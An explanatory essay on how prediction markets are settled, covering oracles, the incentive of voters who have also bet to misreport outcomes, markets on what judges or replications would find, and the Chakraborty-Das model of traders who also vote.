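# Prediction markets as oracles for disputed outcomes, and the problem of voters who have also bet

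## How a prediction market is settled, and why a voter's bet matters

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether a stated event will happen, such as a candidate winning an election or a central bank cutting interest rates. US regulators allowed the University of Iowa to run a small academic one in the early 1990s, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). In 2025, people traded more than $25 billion on US-registered markets, according to *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees these markets. The best-known platforms are Kalshi, a US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a public blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls).

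When a prediction market ends, someone has to decide which traders get the money. On some platforms, the people who decide may have bet on the outcome.

### Shares and prices

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell shares. In a yes/no market, a Yes share pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, while a No share pays $1 if the answer is no and nothing if it is yes. The shares a trader holds are her position. On many platforms, shares are created in pairs: a trader pays in $1, receives one Yes and one No, and sells whichever she does not want. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of market designs, points out that because exactly one share of each pair will pay $1, the platform already holds the money for every payout and has nothing to gain from either answer.

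Suppose Yes shares cost 54 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening expects 60 cents back on each share and buys, while one who thinks it has a 45% chance sells. The price stabilizes where buying and selling balance, and people read 54 cents as a 54% chance.

That reading is only approximate. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a result by the economist Charles Manski: when traders differ in their beliefs or their appetite for risk, the price is not enough to determine their average belief. Bettors have also long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favorite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades. Money spent on shares priced below 10 cents lost about 19 cents on the dollar, but the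 95% confidence interval included zero, and when they grouped related markets and gave each group equal weight, the loss became a gain of about 4%. Prices near either end of the scale therefore deserve some suspicion, though it is hard to say how much.

### Settlement, and two senses of "oracle"

A Yes share in an election market is only a claim until someone or something declares the result. Until then, traders can only sell it to each other. Settlement, which platforms also call resolution, is the declaration and the payment that follows. The source of the answer is the market's oracle, which may be a person, a stream of data or a vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) uses "oracle" to mean the mechanism that determines whether an event occurred and pays out accordingly.

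Because the oracle decides who gets paid, traders are really betting on its ruling. Usually the ruling matches the event. When the two might differ, *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues, the price combines the chance of the event with a guess about how the oracle will treat it, and an observer cannot separate them. In a market on Iran with an April 30 deadline, for example, traders priced Yes at almost nothing because they agreed that an American rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter did not meet the terms of the question. The market settled against them. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), which describes the case, observes that a standard test of trading skill classifies these traders as unskilled losers, although they were responding sensibly to public information about an unclear rule.

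The word "oracle" has a second sense, in which the market itself is the oracle. Two firms that disagree about whether a delivery met its specification could open a market on the question and agree to accept its price as the verdict. Traders still need a reason to bet on the true answer, and ordinarily that reason is that the market will be settled later, which requires an oracle in the first sense.

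One way to settle a market is to use its own price. Rahman and colleagues describe a rule that declares an outcome once its shares have traded above 99 cents for a set time. Holders of the losing shares can defeat the rule by trading those shares among themselves near $1 until it takes effect, which makes the shares worth $1. Opponents of the true answer can also block the rule by selling shares in that answer just below 99 cents. Rahman and colleagues think the rule is too fragile to use alone but might supply a provisional answer that anyone could dispute.

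### What a voter can gain by lying

A voter is anyone whose report helps decide a market's outcome; sources also use the terms arbiter, reporter and juror. Suppose a group of voters settles a yes/no market by majority, and the true answer is No. One voter holds *n* Yes shares, which will pay her $1 each if the group declares Yes.

Her own vote matters only if it changes the result. Call the probability of that *p*. Voting Yes then adds *pn* dollars to the expected value of her shares. Against this stands *L*, the amount she expects to lose in penalties and forgone pay by voting falsely when she could have voted truthfully. Lying pays when

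*pn* > *L*.

What she paid for the shares does not enter, because that money is gone whichever way she votes.

For example, if she holds 10,000 shares, *p* is 0.05 and *L* is $50, the false vote is worth $500 to her and costs her $50. An honest vote would pay her more only if she held fewer than 1,000 shares.

A *p* of 0.05 is plausible. If there are nine voters, and eight of them each independently have a one-in-five chance of answering wrongly, those eight split four against four a little under 5% of the time, and the ninth then decides the outcome. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) shows that under any voting rule with a yes/no result, a single vote can sometimes decide the outcome. If all the voters start at yes and switch to no one at a time, one of those switches must change the value of every share by a full dollar. In a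 token-weighted vote, where each unit of a cryptocurrency counts as one vote, a large holder can have a *p* far above 0.05.

The $50 is the weaker part of the example because it seems to imply that the system punishes lying. The system can only detect disagreement with the majority; if it could detect lies, it would not need a vote. Many designs therefore use slashing, which means taking part of the deposit of anyone who ends up on the losing side.

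In the nine-voter panel with a fine of $54, suppose the other eight voters each have a four-in-five chance of telling the truth. A liar then pays the fine about 94% of the time and an honest voter about 1%, so lying adds roughly $50 to a voter's expected fine, which is *L*. If each of the eight instead has a four-in-five chance of voting for the false answer, perhaps because they have bet on it too, the chance of a four-four split, in which the ninth vote decides the outcome, stays the same. But the honest voter now pays 94% of the time and the liar 1%, so *L* is about minus $50, and even a voter with no shares would expect to lose money by telling the truth.

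Penalizing voters who disagree with the majority encourages them to vote for the answer they expect to win. This favors the true answer as long as voters expect it to win, but a large enough group of voters who have also bet on the outcome can change that expectation.

### How large the temptation can get

A voter's outside stake is whatever she stands to gain or lose from the declared outcome itself, apart from her pay for voting. The obvious form is a position in the market, but a position under another name also counts, as does a bribe from someone else who holds a position. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe caution that one person may trade through several Polymarket accounts, so comparing a list of voters with a list of traders will not show who is on both.

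An outside stake can also favour the truth. If our voter had held 10,000 No shares, she would have had $500 more reason to vote honestly. But late in a market's life, bettors on the two sides tend not to cancel out, because their shares have very different prices. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that once the truth is plain, shares in the losing answer trade near zero, so an attacker can buy them cheaply before trying to manipulate the settlement. At invented prices of 2 cents for Yes, the false answer, and 98 cents for No, $200 buys 10,000 Yes shares or about 204 No shares. Someone who buys the 10,000 Yes shares and then votes Yes has to subtract the $200 this time, but with the earlier figures still comes out about $250 ahead.

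The market's open interest, the total value of positions not yet settled, usually limits how much anyone can gain from a false ruling. If traders hold 50,000 pairs of shares, a false ruling can pay at most $50,000 to people who should have received nothing. Liu and colleagues use open interest to estimate what an attacker could win. Trading volume is a poor substitute, since the same share may change hands many times.

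### Three kinds of manipulation that are not false voting

People use "manipulation" for several practices around prediction markets. In false voting, a voter misreports the outcome of an event that is already over. Three other practices don't involve misreporting.

A trader may buy shares just to move the price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) notes that politicians have bet on themselves to make their chances look better. That misleads anyone reading the forecast, but if the candidate loses, the shares still pay nothing.

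A trader may change the outcome they have bet on. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, give the example of a member of Congress who can bet on a vote and then help decide it. In such a case, the oracle correctly reports an outcome that the trader has altered.

A trader may also move the number that the oracle reads. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after Polymarket launched a five-minute Bitcoin contract, net order flow on the Binance exchange rose by about half in the ten seconds before each close. This increase largely disappeared once Polymarket began settling on a 60-second average price. Even a perfectly honest oracle does not protect against this manipulation, because it accurately reports the distorted price.

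### A false answer and an unclear question

The inequality assumes that there is a true answer to lie about, but a wrong answer is not always a lie. Polymarket sends challenged answers to UMA, a system in which token holders vote on the outcome. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that in 54% of them, the voters ruled only that the answer had been proposed too early. These early proposals seem to result from haste much more often than from fraud.

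Some questions, though, have no single right answer under their own wording. Rahman and colleagues give the example of the 2014 Super Bowl, where bettors disagreed about the colour of the Gatorade poured over the winning coach because he was drenched twice, in different colours. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) adds the 2024 World Blitz chess title, where officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners but the market could pay on only one. A voter who holds Carlsen shares and votes for Carlsen isn't lying, but she has picked the reading that pays her. Liu and colleagues concede that their penalty scheme has no clear meaning here, because there is no correct answer to check her vote against.

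Unclear wording also makes a bet more powerful. If the question in the nine-voter example is so muddled that each of the other eight voters is equally likely to go either way, they split four-four 27% of the time. The fine falls on both sides equally often, so *L* is zero. The voter's 10,000 shares therefore give her a reason worth about $2,700 to prefer one reading, and nothing offsets it. Question writers could reduce this problem by naming the source, stating what happens in a tie, and fixing the cutoff time. Better rules for voters would not help much.

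Formal disputes are rare. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) found them in 0.31% of 529,408 Polymarket markets, although the disputed markets carried 8.6% of the trading volume. The rate was 0.08% for markets that settled on a price feed recorded on a blockchain and 1.01% for those with no identifiable source for the answer. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. These are correlations, and the harder wording may reflect subjects that are difficult to write rules for.

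### Ways to settle a market

Settling involves two jobs, finding a candidate answer and checking it. Designs differ mainly in who does the checking.

- Data feed: a program reads a price or a score from a named source at a fixed time. This is fast and cheap and involves no voters, but it suits only questions with a published, structured answer.
- Operator: the platform's own staff read the rules and decide, as at Kalshi. They can handle almost any question, at the cost of attention to every market, and traders have to trust them.
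- Vote: someone proposes an answer, and if anyone challenges it a group of voters decides. The majority's answer is final, so a false majority faces no correction.
- Vote with review: a party who thinks the vote was wrong can post a bond, money it loses if the appeal fails, and take the case to a more trusted body. In the version that Liu and colleagues propose, the reviewers fine the voters and compensate the losers but leave the original payout standing.
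- No outside verdict: holders of the winning shares buy up the losing ones for next to nothing and cash in each pair for $1. Rahman and colleagues note that this works only while traders agree on who won; in a contentious market the holders of the other shares will not sell cheaply, and the market never settles.

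## Betting on what a judge would decide

Many disputes are not worth paying an expert to judge carefully. Several writers have proposed letting people bet on what a judge, a jury or a repeat experiment would find. Only a few of the questions would actually be decided that way, and the market would serve as the oracle for the rest, with its price accepted as the answer.

### Hanson's hired judges

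The economist Robin Hanson worked out an early version in detail in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990). He complained that universities reward researchers more for being popular than for being right, and proposed markets in which anyone could bet on a disputed scientific claim. One example is Alfred Wegener, whose 1915 theory of continental drift other scientists dismissed for decades and later accepted. Wegener could have offered a small bet, at odds implying a 20% chance, that a panel of geologists would side with him a century later. His opponents would have had to bet against him or accept 20% as the market odds.

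Hanson expected few markets to need a verdict. The judges' fee comes out of the shares, which lose a percentage of their value just before judging, up to a limit fixed in advance. This gives traders a reason to sell before then, and most of them would do so as opinion converges.

Small markets cannot afford a judge, so Hanson suggests an "audit lottery" for them. Suppose John and Mary bet $5 each on whether it will rain. A 10% fee on their $10 raises $1, but the meteorologist who will judge the bet charges $5. The market therefore gambles the $10 for a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, the 10% fee on the $50 covers the meteorologist's charge, and the shares are worth five times as much as before. If it loses, the shares are worthless and nobody needs a verdict. Hanson sees risk aversion as the main limit, since most people would rather have a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 than a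 one-in-a-billion chance of $1 billion.

Hanson also considers bribed and biased judges. Several organizations can offer to judge the same claim, and traders choose whose verdict to bet on, so a lasting gap between the prices is a sign that traders think one of the organizations is biased. Judges might post a large bond that goes to anyone who exposes them. Juries could be drawn by lot from people who have never had a stake in the question.

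The most unusual of these safeguards makes the judge bet by using part of the fee to buy shares in a second market on the same question. A separate panel will judge that market later or with a bigger budget, and the shares pay if the second panel agrees with the first. The judge then has an outside stake in the answer she expects the appeal to produce. If the second panel is honest, this raises the amount she expects to lose by a false verdict, which is *L* in the inequality *pn* > *L*. She may sell the shares at once, but the price she gets depends on what other traders expect of the appeal.

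### Courts, legislatures and "info finance"

Michael Abramowicz, a law professor, extended the idea to government in the book *Predictocracy*. According to Pacific Standard's *Can You Run a Government With Prediction Markets?*, Abramowicz proposes a subsidized market for the courts on what a randomly selected judge or jury would decide. The price would give litigants an estimate of what a case is worth, which they now pay lawyers a great deal to work out.

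For policy, Abramowicz's scheme would have officials act on the market's forecast of whether a later evaluator would approve a decision. Hanson, in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, contrasts this with his own scheme, in which a legislature defines a measure of national welfare and the government adopts any policy that traders clearly expect to raise it. Abramowicz's scheme needs only a later evaluator instead of the agreed measure that Hanson's requires, so it can handle questions where no such measure exists, but its results depend heavily on who the evaluator is.

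Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, credits Hanson with the basic idea in *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024) and extends it. He uses "info finance" to mean starting with "a fact that you want to know" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance*, 2024) and designing a market to reveal it. For each decision, a community that trusts a slow and costly process could open a market on what that process would conclude. It would run the process in perhaps one case in 10,000, chosen at random or because trading was heavy.

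Buterin lists three things the organizer might do in the other 9,999 cases: reverse the trades, pay everyone nothing, or settle on whichever answer the price is closer to. The third option undermines the scheme, because if nearly every market settles on its own price, traders make money by guessing what other traders will do, and the rare verdict hardly matters to them. Markets with no verdict have the same problem.

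### Twenty verdicts for a thousand disputes

Suppose a small-claims service has 1,000 disputes and a hearing costs $2,000. For each dispute, the service opens a yes/no market on whether a judge would find for the claimant. After trading closes, it draws 20 disputes at random and sends them to a judge. In the other 980, the claimant wins if the final price of Yes was above 50 cents.

A trader reads one of the files and thinks the claimant has a 70% chance of winning before a judge. Yes shares cost 60 cents. The service could refund bets on disputes that don't go to a judge, or keep that money and pay 50 times as much on those that do.

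| | Refund unjudged bets | Pay judged bets 50 times over |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute not drawn (980) | 60 cents back | Nothing |
| Dispute drawn (20), judge says yes | $1 | $50 |
| Dispute drawn (20), judge says no | Nothing | Nothing |
| Her expected profit per share | 0.2 cents | 10 cents |

If *q* is the probability she gives to a yes verdict and *c* is the price, her expected profit is (*q* − *c*)/50 with refunds. With scaling it is (1/50) × 50*q* − *c* = *q* − *c*. Both are positive exactly when *q* is greater than *c*, so she buys when she thinks a yes verdict is more likely than the price implies. The 980 disputes that no judge will hear do not change that decision.

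This works only if traders cannot predict which disputes the service will send to the judge. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Replication Markets* that traders who can guess which questions will get an answer may put their effort into those and neglect the rest. Disputes can have different chances of being sent. If a question has probability *p* of going to the judge, multiplying its payoffs by 1/*p* preserves traders' incentive to trade honestly, as long as *p* is never zero.

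*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that fixed rules for choosing options by price, such as always judging the highest-priced cases, can reward false forecasts, while a random rule that gives every option some chance need not. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that when the options are policies, a random rule occasionally requires the organizer to carry out one that traders expect to be worse. Here the harm is much smaller, because an unneeded hearing wastes $2,000.

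Scaling creates risks for both the trader and the service. If the trader spends $600 on 1,000 shares, she has a 1.4% chance of receiving $50,000 and otherwise loses her $600. The service collects about as much as it owes if all the markets are about the same size. But if 999 of them hold $1,000 each and one holds $100,000, drawing the largest leaves the service owing nearly $6 million after collecting $1.1 million. *Proxy Forecasting* warns of these large worst-case losses, which grow as the chance of selection shrinks.

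Judging everything would cost $2 million, while judging 20 disputes costs $40,000. But traders as a group only win money from each other, so the service will probably have to pay them to read dull files. If an expected reward of $100 per dispute is enough, that adds $100,000, for a total of $140,000, which is 93% less than judging everything. Refunds don't reduce this cost, because when only one market in 50 pays out, the service has to put $5,000 into each judged market to offer an expected $100. If each dispute takes $1,960 worth of traders' work, the service saves nothing.

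Another weakness of the refund version is that the people in the dispute can bet. Suppose a claimant has a $10,000 case that a judge would uphold only 30% of the time. She buys 20,000 Yes shares at an average of 50 cents, enough to hold the price above 50. On average she loses $4,000 if a judge hears the case, but there is a 98% chance that she gets a refund and wins the dispute, so her expected loss on the shares is only $80, compared with the full $4,000 under scaling.

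Hanson answers this sort of manipulation with an invented story about a food company that considers betting to lower the odds that its peanut butter is deadly. The company accepts the odds instead, because speculators, and perhaps some of its own employees, would bet against it and take its money. This reply is reasonable when the bets will pay out, but refunds remove 98% of the speculators' reward for opposing the manipulator.

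### Markets on repeated experiments

The best evidence comes from science, where the "judge" is a research team that repeats a published study with new data. A market on the study usually pays people who bet Yes if the team finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

Liu, Gordon and colleagues summarize four such projects, covering 41 psychology studies, 18 in experimental economics, 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 24 more in psychology. The organizers recruited researchers through mailing lists and blogs, surveyed them without paying for accuracy, then let them trade for about two weeks. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right for 73% of the 104 studies.

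That is better than chance, though not by a huge margin. In large replication projects, between 39% and 62% of studies held up, so someone who always guessed the more common result would have been right between half and three-fifths of the time. The surveys were only somewhat less accurate than the markets, so much of the accuracy may come from asking informed people, with betting adding a little. These projects also replicated every study they put on the market, so they could not show how traders behave when most questions will never be answered.

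In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called SCORE to rate the credibility of social and behavioral research. One of its forecasting teams, Replication Markets, set out to price claims from about 3,000 papers, although other teams planned only about 250 replications. In the first round, 218 people made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, an average of fewer than six per claim.

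The replications would also take a year or more, and the team worried that forecasters would lose interest. It therefore gave monthly prizes for survey answers, which it scored without waiting for any replication. The scoring method, a form of peer prediction, uses everyone's forecasts to construct a stand-in for the true answer and to estimate how often the stand-in is wrong. Suppose the stand-in is wrong one time in five, whichever answer is true. A forecaster then receives 4/3 of the score she earns against the stand-in, minus 1/3 of the score she would have earned against the opposite answer. On average the errors cancel, and she receives the score she would have earned against the true answer. This depends on estimating the error rate correctly, which is difficult if the forecasters share a mistake.

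The replication results appeared in April 2026. SCORE had sampled 3,900 papers, according to the Population Association of America's notice *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 of those papers, and 151 of the claims (55%) replicated. So about 4% of the sampled papers got a "judge" in the form of a replication attempt, close to the 2% in the example.

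*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, a summary from the Center for Open Science, which coordinated much of the work, describes people's predictions as reasonably accurate. It draws on Replication Markets and on repliCATS, a second project that used a different method. This suggests that people can forecast replications even when most of them will never happen. It is weaker evidence for the payment rule, because the finding does not separate the effect of betting from that of simply asking people for a forecast.

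Crowds can also predict how actual judges will rule. *Crowdsourcing “can accurately predict court decisions 80% of time” says study*, in Legal Futures, reports on work by Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman on the US Supreme Court. A reader, Richard Moorhead, commented that the method depends partly on picking the best forecasters from a large pool, and asked where such a pool would come from for ordinary cases. Small-claims disputes would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse.

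### Predicting one evaluator

In 2019–20 a group of forecasting researchers tried the idea on one person's judgment. *Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes how the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the Industrial Revolution, and spent three minutes on a first estimate of each claim's accuracy. Forecasters then predicted how accurate she would think each claim was after about 45 minutes of research. She chose eight of the ten at random and spent six hours researching them.

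The combined predictions of nineteen forecasters, mostly people already interested in forecasting, had an average log score of −0.5, where zero is perfect. That is roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own first estimates scored about −4, comparable to giving a 5% chance to an event that then happens. A second group, recruited from an online platform for paid microtasks, also scored about −4.

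The gap between the groups is hard to interpret because the platform workers spent less effort, had less experience, and did not know who would judge the claims. Not knowing the judge may have mattered a good deal, since the task was to predict her decisions.

However, the organizers estimated that a prediction from the 19 forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. At that rate, the thousand disputes would cost $2.4 million in forecasting plus $40,000 in hearings, while a judge could hear them all for $2 million. Most of the benefit came from the first two predictions on each question, so a smaller group might have been much cheaper, and forecasters can work in parallel, unlike a single expert. The organizers called the project an exploration and made some choices as they went, including doubling the forecasters' pay after seeing the results. Because eight questions in ten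 went to the judge, the project also provides little evidence of how people would forecast if only one in 50 did.

Kleros, which runs a blockchain-based arbitration service with jurors drawn by lot, has since built a market for Buterin's version. In *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*, traders bet on how the company's technology chief, Clément Lesaege, would rate 16 films. He watches five: the three with the highest prices, one chosen at random, and one he picks himself. Bets on the other 11 settle at a neutral value. The company described this as a low-stakes test of its interface.

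Its way of choosing films has the flaw that *Securities Based Decision Markets* describes. A trader who thinks a film is overpriced can sell, but selling may push it out of the top three, in which case she probably wins nothing for being right. Buying makes a verdict more likely, which gives buyers an advantage, so prices near the top may be too high. A related method has already been applied to larger sums in a funding round for open-source software, where $350,000 was approved for allocation with the help of markets on how expert judges would value each project.

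### Forecasting the judge's mistakes

Traders in all these markets make money by predicting the verdict, so if they expect the judge to be wrong, they bet on the wrong answer.

Random mistakes do limited damage because a reader who knows the error rate can correct for them, which nobody can do for an unknown bias. Suppose a judge gets one in five true claims and one in five false ones wrong. A claim that every trader knows to be true will then trade at 80 cents, and one they know to be false at 20 cents. A price of 62 cents therefore means a 70% chance that the claim is true.

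A replication is a noisy way to settle a market. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalyzed the SCORE data and found that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Depending on the statistical method used to combine the two, 59% to 81% of the pairs showed a real effect. With the same data, the choice of method could therefore change whether a market pays Yes or No in more than a fifth of cases.

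Abramowicz's answer is to leave the judge's identity open. If traders forecast how officials will see a decision ten years from now, they have to average over the people who might hold office by then, so individual quirks and party loyalties should partly cancel. Bayesian Investor's *Predictocracy part 1* (2008), a review of the book, accepts this but objects that it does nothing about biases that officials share, such as wanting more power than the public should want them to have. The objection seems right, because choosing a judge at random from a biased group doesn't remove the bias its members share.

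The forecasts may also influence the judge. If she defers to the price, traders are predicting a verdict that their own trades helped to produce. Before Van Nostrand ruled, the organizers gave her the forecasters' sources and reasoning but removed their opinions and numbers. She saw the full predictions afterwards and changed none of her answers. The organizers still listed the filtered comments as a possible source of bias.

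### When the judge has a bet

A single judge is the extreme case of the voter in the inequality *pn* > *L*: her *p* is 1 because her answer alone decides the outcome.

Random judging changes how much she can gain by lying. Suppose she holds 10,000 shares in the false answer to one of the thousand disputes, bought at 2 cents each, and knows that she will be the judge if the service draws it. If every dispute got a verdict, lying would earn her $9,800. With refunds, her expected profit before the draw is only $196, because the dispute has a one-in-50 chance of being judged. With scaling, it is $9,800 again. Scaling by 50 therefore gives a dishonest judge more reason to cheat, as well as giving honest traders a reason to study the file.

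The incentive to lie is stronger after the draw. If the case a judge has bet on is selected, a false verdict makes her shares worth $10,000 with refunds and $500,000 with scaling. Scaling therefore raises the limit on what she can gain by lying from the open interest to 50 times that amount. It also puts judges who have not bet at risk of corruption, since a bettor with those shares could offer them a very large bribe.

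One precaution is to choose the judge after trading closes, so that she cannot buy shares once she knows she will rule, and to keep her name secret until the verdict. A bettor would then have to bribe potential judges in advance. If the judge is drawn at random from a pool of 200, a bettor who bribes ten people in the pool has a 5% chance of having bribed the judge.

Choosing the judge late does not help if she already holds shares. In a small scientific field, the people competent to judge a claim may be the same people who bet on it. The organizer must then ban judges from betting or exclude anyone with a position from judging, and either rule requires knowing who made each trade. Hanson proposes that trading houses keep private records that criminal investigators could demand. These might expose a judge who bets under her own name, but not one who has a friend bet for her.

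SCORE reduced the problem by dividing the work. The Replication Markets team collected forecasts, other teams ran the replications, and reviewers approved each replication plan in advance. A replicator with a secret bet could still have influenced the result somewhat, but less than a judge who can simply announce one.

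## A model of two traders who also vote

SCORE could give forecasting and judging to different teams. On a committee or a small project, though, the people who know most about an outcome often also decide it, and a market that excluded them would lose much of its information. The computer scientists Mithun Chakraborty and Sanmay Das modelled what happens when such people trade first and then vote on the payout. They outlined the model in the 2014 preprint that gave the example of the member of Congress, and analyzed it in full in *Trading on a Rigged Game* (2016).

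### A market maker that pays for better forecasts

In the model, two traders, Alice and Bob, trade with an automated market maker and not with each other. The market maker uses a market scoring rule, which Robin Hanson invented. It always quotes a price, which traders raise by buying and lower by selling. When the market ends, the market maker pays each trader according to how much closer to the final payout she moved the price. A trader who moved it further away owes money.

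Let *s*(*r*, *v*) be the score of a forecast *r* when the payout turns out to be *v*. A trader who moves the price from *r*₁ to *r*₂ receives

*s*(*r*₂, *v*) − *s*(*r*₁, *v*).

A common choice is the quadratic rule, *s*(*r*, *v*) = *v*² − (*v* − *r*)². Her profit is then (*v* − *r*₁)² − (*v* − *r*₂)², the squared error of the price before her trade minus the squared error of the price after it.

Suppose one unit of score is worth $100. If Alice moves the price from 50 to 75 cents and the payout is $1, she earns 100 × (0.5² − 0.25²), or $18.75. If the payout is zero, she loses $31.25. This is the same as buying 50 shares at an average of 62.5 cents.

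A trader who cannot affect the payout expects to earn most by moving the price to her estimate of that payout. The sponsor pays only the difference between the last score and the first, because the scores in between cancel. With a starting price of 50 cents, that is at most $25, whether two people trade or 2,000. Hanson (2007) also notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that groups cost no more than individuals. The rule also works when there are too few traders for an ordinary market, since nobody has to wait for someone to take the other side.

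### The order of moves

Before trading begins, Alice and Bob each receive evidence that points to 0 or 1 and may be wrong. Both know how reliable such evidence is, but neither sees the other's. Alice uses hers to estimate *q*₀, the probability that Bob's evidence points to 0. The game then has four steps.

1. The price starts at 50 cents.
2. Alice trades, and everyone sees the new price.
3. Bob trades too, unless he is absent from the market, which happens with a known probability *π*.
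4. Alice and Bob vote 0 or 1 at the same time. Each share pays the average of the two votes: nothing, 50 cents or $1.

Alice always trades. Bob may or may not trade, but he doesn't choose which. Anyone who trades cares only about their own trading profit. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes as his evidence suggests, and he represents people whose behaviour the market does not change. A "vote" can be any action that affects the outcome, such as an engineer doing her part to release a product on time.

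Nobody ever learns the true answer, and traders are neither paid nor penalized for voting, so *L* is zero in the inequality *pn* > *L*. Each vote changes the payout by 50 cents a share, so a position of any size gives a trader enough reason to vote for it.

### Working back from the vote

If Alice has moved the price to 75 cents, she holds 50 shares, and voting 1 instead of 0 adds $25 to their value whatever Bob does. Her trade therefore reveals that she will vote 1 if she bought and 0 if she sold.

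Suppose Alice has bought, leaving the price at *r*. If Bob also votes 1, the payout will be $1, so he can push the price to $1 and earn 100(1 − *r*)² dollars. If he votes 0, the payout will be 50 cents, so he can push the price back to 50 cents and earn 100(*r* − 0.5)² dollars. At 74 cents, agreeing with Alice earns him $6.76 and disagreeing earns him $5.76. At 76 cents, the figures are reversed.

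Bob will join Alice at any price up to 75 cents, where he earns $6.25 whether or not he joins her. His own evidence doesn't affect his decision. By choosing the price, Alice also chooses how Bob will vote if he trades.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Chakraborty and Das find two kinds, and which one occurs depends mainly on how likely Bob is to trade. In both examples below, Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's evidence points to 1, so *q*₀ is 0.25.

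Suppose first that Bob is as likely to trade as not. Alice moves the price to 75 cents and votes 1. If Bob trades, he moves the price to $1 and also votes 1. The sponsor loses the full $25, of which Alice gets $18.75 and Bob $6.25. If Bob doesn't trade, he might vote 0, in which case Alice loses $6.25. Her expected profit is about $15.63.

Chakraborty and Das call this equilibrium collusive, although the two traders never need to speak to each other. The price is also a poor forecast. Alice expects an average payout of about 94 cents, but she stops at 75 because Bob would no longer cooperate at any higher price. She would stop at the same price if *q*₀ were 0.1 or 0.4, so an observer learns only that she thinks Bob's evidence is more likely to point to 1 than to 0.

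Now suppose there is a 98% chance that Bob is absent. Securing his vote is no longer worth the trouble, and Alice moves the price to 86.75 cents, which is exactly the payout she expects:

- Bob is absent and votes 1 (73.5%): the payout is $1.
- Bob is absent and votes 0 (24.5%): the payout is 50 cents.
- Bob trades, sees a price above 75 cents and votes 0 (2%): the payout is 50 cents.

She expects to make $13.51 this way, compared with about $12.63 if she had stopped at 75 cents. Someone who knows *π* can work out *q*₀ from the price where she does stop. If different evidence would have given Alice a different *q*₀, they can also work out what evidence she received.

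An informative price does not guarantee an honest vote. In both kinds of equilibrium, Alice votes for whichever answer she thinks Bob's evidence supports. Suppose the true answer is 0 nine times in ten and each person's evidence is wrong 40% of the time. If Alice's evidence points to 1, she still thinks there is a 57% chance that Bob's points to 0, so she votes 0.

For the quadratic rule, when *q*₀ is below one half, Alice chooses the informative price if

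*π*²(1 − *q*₀)² + *πq*₀ > 3/4.

With *q*₀ at 0.25, this requires *π* to be above 0.9537, the value Chakraborty and Das give in the preprint, so Bob must have less than a 5% chance of trading. The preprint also covers the logarithmic rule, *s*(*r*, *v*) = *v* ln *r* + (1 − *v*) ln(1 − *r*), which is the standard choice, and a third called the spherical rule. The three rules differ in how far Alice can move the price before Bob stops colluding, and therefore in how Alice and Bob split the profit from colluding.

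| Rule | Highest price at which Bob joins Alice | Alice's share of the profit | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 80 cents | 68% | 32% |
| Quadratic | 75 cents | 75% | 25% |
| Spherical | 72.75 cents | 78% | 22% |

Under all three rules, the collusive equilibrium arises if the chance that Bob will trade is greater than one in five. The informative equilibrium therefore looks like a special case, at least with two voters.

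*On the Aggregation of Subjective Inputs from Multiple Sources* (Chakraborty, 2017), a dissertation that gives the full proofs, also covers cases where the two answers are equally likely at the start. Under the logarithmic rule, if each person's evidence is wrong 10% of the time, prices are informative only when Bob is at least 96% likely to be absent. Alice always votes honestly in these cases, so the harm comes from Bob's vote. His evidence contradicts hers 18% of the time, but if he trades in the collusive equilibrium, he ignores it when he votes, so his vote adds nothing to hers.

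### Students who bet on their teachers' ratings

Chakraborty, Das and three colleagues had run markets of this kind with students before they built the model. *Instructor Rating Markets* (2013) describes the markets, which covered ten classes at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the fall of 2010. Anyone there could trade shares in a class, but only students taking the class could rate its instructor. At the end of each of five periods, most of them about two weeks long, a share paid the instructor's average rating on a scale from 0 to 100. Students could give only 0 or 100 at first, but the organizers later added 50 as a neutral choice.

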